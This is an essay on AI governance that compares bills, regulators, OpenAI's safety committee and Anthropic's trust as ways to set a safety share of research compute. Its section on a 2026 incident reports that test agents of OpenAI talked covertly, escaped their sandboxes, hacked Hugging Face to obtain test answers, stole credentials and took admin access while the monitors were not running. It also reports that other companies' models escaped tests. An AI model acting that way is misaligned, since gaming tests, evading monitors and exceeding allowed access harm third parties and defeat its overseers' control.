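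Häggström, a critic of the race to build stronger AI, thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so six waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei has said that the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

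Anthropic's other step, putting off a training run by six weeks, delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company has better methods to use when the run starts. If a regulator controls only training runs or releases, and not research, these unused improvements can pile up and then produce a sudden jump in capabilities.

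### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have put forward. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the lightest requirements. The version introduced in July called for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). IFP adds that companies would have to send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding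 federal safety standards. A regulator with these powers might learn a good deal about a company's research without being able to redirect it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The company could still do as much capabilities research as it liked on unreleased models, and that research may pose most of the danger at crunch time.

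The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving an outside body control over how companies divide their compute. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could presumably cap compute for capabilities research. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, but they describe no power to set a minimum for safety research.

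Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on inputs would begin in July 2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by then or soon after.

### Europe, self-regulation and a government project

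The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

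These powers depend mostly on a company wanting to sell a model in Europe. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, much of a company's internal research could be outside the Commission's authority. The Commission can make a release expensive or impossible, but it has no power to tell a company how to divide its compute.

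Another possible model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a similar body for AI. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The companies would fund the body, so it could pay market wages, and they could lend it staff to help write the audit rules.

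Mark is thinking of safety tests before release, but the same body could set a minimum safety share of compute for all its members. Its directors might not need to care more about safety than the companies do. The two rival companies in the earlier example, which end up at 20% each, would both choose 40% if they decided together. A joint body could therefore solve much of the competition problem. It would do less about the risks that companies impose on everybody else, because the companies would have little reason to consider them.

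A government could also take over AI development and set the safety share itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer but does not recommend one. Under its proposals, Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model. The board would also approve limits on what AI systems doing research could do by themselves, and the project would plan in advance how to use those systems for safety work. But a government that ran the project to beat China would face the same temptation as a company, and no regulator would oversee it.

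### Capture by the industry

AI companies have the money and the expertise to influence any body that regulates them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked that the government set the safety standards and that companies have no power to set their own.

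Anthropic's lobbying gives critics evidence that even a company that asks for regulation may settle for weak rules in private. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The plan Amodei published a month later was stronger.

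Mark replies that every system is open to capture, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. A self-regulatory body would at least give the government and outsiders a formal role. That is a fair argument for having a body rather than none, but it doesn't show that companies should hold seats on it.

A simple rule offers better protection. A company can argue for months about whether a model is safe, but it has less to argue about if the law sets the figure at 15% and the auditor finds 22%. It would still fight over how to classify its work, which is one reason to publish the figures. State laws also offer some protection, because a state could still impose stricter rules if companies captured the federal regulator. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents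 the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Amodei takes a similar view of federal law.

### Misuse by the government

A government could also use an AI authority against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to take this risk seriously. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

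Courts have reached different conclusions about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

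The government has already used a security power against a company that wanted limits on its own technology. An official who could declare a company's research too risky would have another such power, and courts would struggle to tell an honest judgment from a vindictive one. The AI Futures Project sees being harder to abuse as an important advantage of compute limits. The same percentage applies to every company, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a violation would leave clearer evidence than one who slanted a risk assessment. A hostile government also couldn't use a minimum safety share to make a company do less safety research.

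IFP wants to avoid creating any regulatory apparatus that the government is likely to misuse, and Amodei wants decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process. Neither proposal would make the regulator independent of the president. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at any time. An independent agency might not be much safer, since the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter lets presidents dismiss the heads of most such agencies. In Rogoff's terms, Congress would be delegating the decision to an agent whom the president can replace with somebody less concerned about safety.

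### Weak expertise

The government may not have enough people who understand the work. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and says managing a response to automated research would probably take far more. An understaffed regulator would depend on the companies to explain their own research.

An outside body would need less expertise if it had an easier task. Checking that a company used 15% of its chip-hours for capabilities research is hard, but much easier than estimating the chance of a takeover. Putting auditors inside the companies would also help. METR already has roughly employee-level access at Anthropic, and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. AI systems could do some of the auditing too. The AI Futures Project notes that an auditor can wipe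 an AI's memory afterwards, so a company needn't fear that the AI will carry secrets to a rival.

The auditors would then rely on AI systems much like the ones they were checking, perhaps from the same company. Choosing the percentage would still take expert judgment, even if measuring it did not.

### Foreign rivals

American limits wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is its compute, about nine times China's. This advantage should become more important as AI takes over more research, because chips increasingly do the work of researchers.

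A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose China has 1 unit of AI compute and America has 9, and China uses 64% of its compute, or 0.64 units, for capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example. A 15% cap would leave America 1.35 units for this work, about twice as much as China. A 5% cap would leave it 0.45, less than China, although America's published safety research would also improve capabilities somewhat in both countries.

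Parrack considers the objection that the comparison looks worse if China pools its compute and American companies don't. Three equal American companies under a 15% cap would have 0.45 units each, while a single Chinese project would have 0.64. China might also obtain more chips if export controls failed.

The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. A compute cap would make this easy, because the chips would already be running and companies could switch them from serving customers to research. But companies would also know those chips were available whenever they asked the government to lift the cap, and they could always cite China as the reason.

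## Board safety committees: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

An authority over compute could also be a committee of a company's board. This wouldn't need a new law, and the members could see research that a regulator might never hear about. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already has the legal power to stop the company from releasing a model, but it is much less clear whether it has any say over how the company divides its compute.

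### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, less than ten days after the company dissolved the Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Four directors were named to lead it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was also OpenAI's chief executive, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

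In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier. D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, stayed on alongside Paul Nakasone, a retired army general. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. The board set out these powers in a document dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

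The committee nearly lost its importance that December, when OpenAI proposed to separate its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general oversee charities, and Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are everyone. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California reviewed OpenAI's plans for about a year. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 commitments.

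Under the new structure, the nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission). The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board.

### What the agreements allow

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest public description of the committee's powers. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar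 commitments.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule comes close to legally requiring them to act like the authority in the compute model that does not want a lead over rivals. A director who follows it could worry about a careless rival, because that affects humanity, but would ignore what a delay costs investors.

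The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what a director is considering. A director who wants to protect the share price can argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI leads the industry, and may sincerely believe it. The mission also has no numerical target to compare with results. The committee has a lot of what Debelle and Fischer call goal independence, but outsiders can't easily tell when the committee has failed.

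The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The attorneys general can at least monitor the process. The foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet every quarter with the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who can sue in San Francisco over a breach of the agreement.

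### Does "safety and security" include compute?

The California agreement does not mention the division of compute, and no other public text settles whether the committee has authority over it. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against the original restructuring, argued that the committee may be able to decide for itself what counts as safety and security.

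The committee's powers arguably extend to compute. It oversees practices in "model development" as well as deployment, and these surely include how much research goes into making a model safe. Halting a release is the most drastic measure the agreement names, so the committee can presumably require smaller ones, such as having the company devote another month of research compute to a model's safety before releasing it.

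But the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before October 2025. The publicly known parts of that practice concern evaluations and launches, and there is no public record of the committee reviewing a compute budget. A right to approve plans is also different from a right to give orders, so the committee may be able to reject a plan that gives safety too little compute but not write a better one.

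Another clause might give the foundation some compute directly. It requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Whitmer thinks the SSC could use this clause to demand staff, models and compute for its oversight work. The foundation could perhaps also run its own safety research on the company's chips, since the foundation's 2020 certificate of incorporation lists conducting AI research among its purposes.

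The foundation has shown little sign of planning to do this. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety".

### Two formal delays

The committee has used its power over releases at least twice. On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee's requests for more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back.

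Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, found the testimony about delays encouraging but noted that OpenAI has disclosed little about when or why they happened. Without those details, it's hard to know how much the testimony proves. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because it asked for only a few days when little was at stake. The committee has not faced a public test like the one the Federal Reserve faced when it raised rates in September 2026.

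Delaying a launch also has the same weakness as the MONITOR Act's licences, since capabilities research can continue in the meantime. The company might even use the finished model in that research, unless the committee restricts internal use.

### The Hugging Face incident

The escape that forced OpenAI to pause training in July 2026 happened before any release. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. Its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

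Not For Private Gain's report assembles most of this timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated from one another begin exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI notices as early as that month but doesn't understand the significance. |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
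| July 4 | The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI's repairs wipe the message board. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate. |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in, having also reported it to law enforcement. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |
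| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation. |

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had carried out the attack.

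Staff had seen several warning signs by then, though perhaps nobody had connected them. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring its internal AI systems, but it later acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decision to resume testing on July 7. Kolter was entitled to any safety information that reached the company's directors, but such information reaches them only if managers recognise a problem and report it. The team that saw the message board in May didn't realise what it had found. Staff could also go to the committee directly. However, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned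 the committee that former colleagues had become afraid to speak after OpenAI fired the three writers in October.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. This is part of the committee's job, but the investigation covers failures that the committee itself may have missed.

### What OpenAI and its critics say

After the attack, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also said the incident hadn't affected customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

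In August, OpenAI decided that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. It paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met a stricter security standard, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. So OpenAI does sometimes let a safety decision determine how it uses its research chips. It hasn't disclosed whether the committee asked for the pause.

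Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for this but objects to the order of events. OpenAI's safety policy, last updated in April 2025, specified no safeguards for models at the critical level because the company intended to add them before any model reached it. It worked them out only after its agents had attacked another company. A promise to decide on safety's share of compute when the danger arrives could easily be kept too late as well.

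On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape and later obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

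A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He is right that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain still considers OpenAI's case the most serious, because its agents worked together and exploited previously unknown flaws, whereas the other companies' models had accidental access to the internet.

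Whitmer and his coauthors at Not For Private Gain aren't neutral observers. Whitmer is a lawyer for the advocacy groups behind Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a November suit against OpenAI and four other AI developers. But OpenAI could answer many of Not For Private Gain's questions about the committee by publishing a few documents.

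### How independent is the committee?

The committee's members serve part-time. Kolter also runs a university department, and D'Angelo runs a company. They oversee a business whose agents can exchange tens of thousands of messages before anyone understands what is happening. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for the podcast, thought dozens of technical advisers and other staff wouldn't be excessive for the job.

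As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive. It could afford to hire staff for the committee, since its shares in the company were worth close to $200 billion. It can also demand staff from the company, although people on loan from OpenAI might hesitate to criticise managers they will soon work for again.

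Outside assessors could fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day California sued, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The assessors would strengthen the committee most if they reported to it directly rather than through management.

The overlap between the two boards is harder to fix. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that this keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". This has some merit, because two hostile boards could paralyse the company, and directors who know the business may make better decisions about it. But delegation only helps if the body given authority has different preferences from the one it restrains.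 Directors who work to make OpenAI grow may find it hard to ignore growth when they act for the foundation, and the annual training on the two sets of duties that the agreement requires probably won't change that.

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, adds that he holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that use OpenAI's products.

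The foundation also has money at stake. It holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. The ban on considering stockholders' interests removes the wish for a lead over competitors, but the warrant and the directors' business ties could bring it back.

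### The second independent seat

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. OpenAI filled the seat on September 9 with Paul Christiano, who led its alignment work from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop training models on human feedback, the method that made chatbots practical. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

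The California agreement requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the foundation's board. This could mean that OpenAI had to move an existing director off the company's board, as it had said it would. Delaware's version requires only two directors who don't serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets it. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, though it calls the appointment the bare minimum.

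Christiano's appointment is probably the closest any AI company has come to appointing Rogoff's conservative central banker, because he has publicly expressed strong concern about safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and he lists "slowing development as necessary" among the steps developers can take. Speaking as a private citizen in November, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

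Christiano has only one vote, though. If the committee's other members haven't changed, it now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. If the five would ideally give safety 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60% of research compute, a majority vote would probably settle on 20%, even if the strictest member wanted 90%. In Rogoff's model, appointing a stricter person always makes policy stricter because one person decides, whereas a committee's decision depends on the member in the middle. A strict member can still persuade colleagues, and Christiano's technical knowledge should help him.

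He also keeps his job as a technical adviser at CAISI, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation presents his government experience as a strength, but keeping that job means the committee's newest expert is part-time as well.

Christiano wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify, and the company's annual report on its mission could help them. OpenAI agreed to publish one at least once a year, so the first was due by about the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include the contract behind the committee's approval right, the committee's resources, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack.

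### What the committee would need to set a safety share

The committee would first need clear authority over research compute. The foundation's board could grant this in a new written consent after notifying California. The foundation would probably also have to change its contract with the company, but it has a strong bargaining position because it appoints the company's directors.

The simplest arrangement might be to require the committee's approval for each quarter's compute budget. OpenAI was already setting budgets quarterly when the Superalignment team ran short of chips. The effect would depend on which budget applies after a rejection. Suppose safety currently gets 10% of research compute, which is what the executives want, and the committee wants 30%. If the old budget stays in force, the executives can keep safety at 10% by proposing the same share every quarter. If a rejection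 automatically raises the safety share to 30%, the committee can get the share it wants by rejecting the executives' budget.

A harsher default could backfire. If rejecting a budget raised the share to 50%, a committee that wants 30% and minds overshooting as much as undershooting would accept any budget with a share above 10%. The best default is therefore the share the committee wants, and the committee should be able to revise it as the danger changes.

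The committee would also need its own figures on how the company uses compute. Larsen and Dean's system of job logs and independent audits could work inside one company, and the committee would need technical staff to check which jobs were really safety research. These staff would have to follow the research as it happened, because a review just before launch comes after the company has used the compute.

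Finally, most of the committee's members should neither sit on the company's board nor do business with OpenAI. The foundation could add two more members like Christiano, leaving the three dual directors in a minority. It would also have to back the committee when a decision proved expensive. Wiblin wondered whether the members would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions, and the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023 probably made that harder. With a safety share, they would have to hold firm every quarter, with no finished product to inspect and often no visible emergency to justify setting the compute aside.

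## Trusts that appoint directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) own no equity in the company, but they control a special class of stock that lets them elect most of its directors. They have to act through those directors, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop a release by its own vote.

Anthropic explained the reasons for this design in 2023. Under ordinary company law, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have little incentive to protect everybody else, even when the company's products could do great harm. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. That form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but gives them no incentive to do so, and Anthropic wanted the trust to provide one. The trust mainly addresses the harm a company can do to outsiders. But Anthropic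 also wanted a structure "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", so it expected that somebody might later be tempted to get around the trust.

### From trustees to chips

The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, the directors oversee the managers, and the managers divide the compute. A trustee's concern for safety can get lost at any of these steps.

The trust's independence can be weakened by how trustees are chosen. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones for one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. The trustees needn't take the advice, but they would probably hesitate to elect somebody the company strongly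 opposed.

The directors may then be less strict than the trustees who chose them. Suppose the trust's four directors would give safety 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% of research compute, and the other three would give it 20%. A majority vote settles on 25%, because the trust's directors have a majority of only one, and the least strict of them can join the other three to defeat anything higher.

The trust loses even that majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, points out that the trust had only three directors in place in October 2026. They were Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth seat in May, and the trust had not replaced him. The other three directors were Dario Amodei;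 his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and a director elected by investors. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. In the example above, losing any one of the four strict directors would let Dario Amodei keep the safety share at 20%.

The managers have the most direct control over how compute is divided. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Dividing chips between teams each quarter presumably counts as management. The directors could insist on approving the compute budget, but they would depend on the managers to tell them which work was really safety research.

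Small losses of influence add up between the trustees and the final division of compute. Suppose the trustees want 40% of research compute to go to safety and the company would otherwise choose 20%. If directors, managers and research teams each pass on 70% of the increase that reaches them, safety gets about 27%. If each passes on 90%, it gets about 35%.

The trustees can remove the directors they elected, and a board can replace a chief executive. These powers are strong but poorly suited to adjusting a budget. A central bank can raise interest rates by a quarter of a point, whereas trustees who want to raise safety's share of compute by five percentage points can only persuade people or threaten to dismiss them. Finding new directors is also slow. By early October, Kreps's seat had been empty for about five months, longer than the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei proposed.

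Anthropic has to warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That seems true only indirectly, since the warning gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object. Moving compute from one team to another is unlikely to trigger a warning.

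According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees have a broad power to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer data or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees could probably already request a quarterly figure for the safety share, since it would reveal nothing about customers and should take little work to produce if the company keeps decent records.

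### The founders' share and the other classes

Anthropic's plan for going public divides its stock into five classes. The table combines descriptions from Anthropic's prospectus and from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the cofounders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
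| E | Employees other than the cofounders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven cofounders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

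The trust and the founders can therefore elect the whole board together. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, and they could give away nearly all of that without losing their majority vote. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the founders' votes follow those of public investors.

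The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms would slow a takeover of the board, much as they do at the Federal Reserve. But the founders could easily still be there in 2028, and if crunch time comes by then, they would control most of the votes that the trustees don't.

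The board also has a safety and risk committee. The trust appointed both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, to the board, so the trustees' views would most naturally reach safety decisions through this committee. It could ask for the right to approve the compute budget, as OpenAI's committee might. But OpenAI's committee is also backed by written commitments to two attorneys general, because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, and its committee's authority depends on the board that created it.

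Another committee nominates directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic chose to list its shares, normally expects independent directors to do the nominating, but it exempts companies that a single party controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and KSL reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal control therefore gave an executive it is supposed to check a larger role in choosing directors.

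### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The designers called this a failsafe, and the required supermajority increased as the trust gained power.

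The figure most often given for the failsafe is 85%. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, which automatically compares claims with documents, found it in an older version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. From November 2025, changing the trust's terms required either 85% of the voting power or an alternative process involving 75% of the founders' voting common stock. An automated check is weak evidence for such an important number, and the number may no longer apply. Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust. Under that version, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent and several supermajorities. loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

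Three weeks later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' special stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI writes that its holders vote on specified protections. Employees who leave for a rival lose the stock, so a competitor can't gain influence over the trust by hiring Anthropic's staff.

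These changes shift the main threat to the trust from investors to the founders. In June, Fortune (2026) discussed a paper that compared the two companies' structures and emphasised a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The founders' 50.1% makes an investor revolt much less dangerous. If ending the trust still took 85% of all votes, public investors could never reach that figure alone, and the founders would need about 70% of the public vote to reach it. On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders have to persuade their own staff rather than any outside investors.

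Employees might be good guardians of the trust. Many joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and about a tenth signed the July letter on pacing AI. They would also know more than outside investors about whether the trustees were being reasonable. But employees usually own ordinary shares too, and the founders are their bosses. When OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman in 2023, the staff sided with him.

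Anthropic has also planned for the trust's stock passing to someone else. According to KSL, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This offers some protection, but the purpose is broad enough for a director to justify a very wide range of compute budgets.

Some of the arrangement is still hard for outsiders to see. In October loops asked Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement because it might limit the trust's choice of directors. The trust appears to be a party to that agreement. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. The trust doesn't have to make public filings of its own, so outsiders may learn who the trustees appoint but not what the trustees asked for.

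### A central banker joins the trust

On July 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke had joined the trust. Bernanke won a Nobel Prize in 2022 for work on banks and financial crises. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, which gave him experience making unpopular decisions as an appointed official. But Anthropic expects him to contribute mainly to its research on how AI affects the economy, which has little to do with dividing compute.

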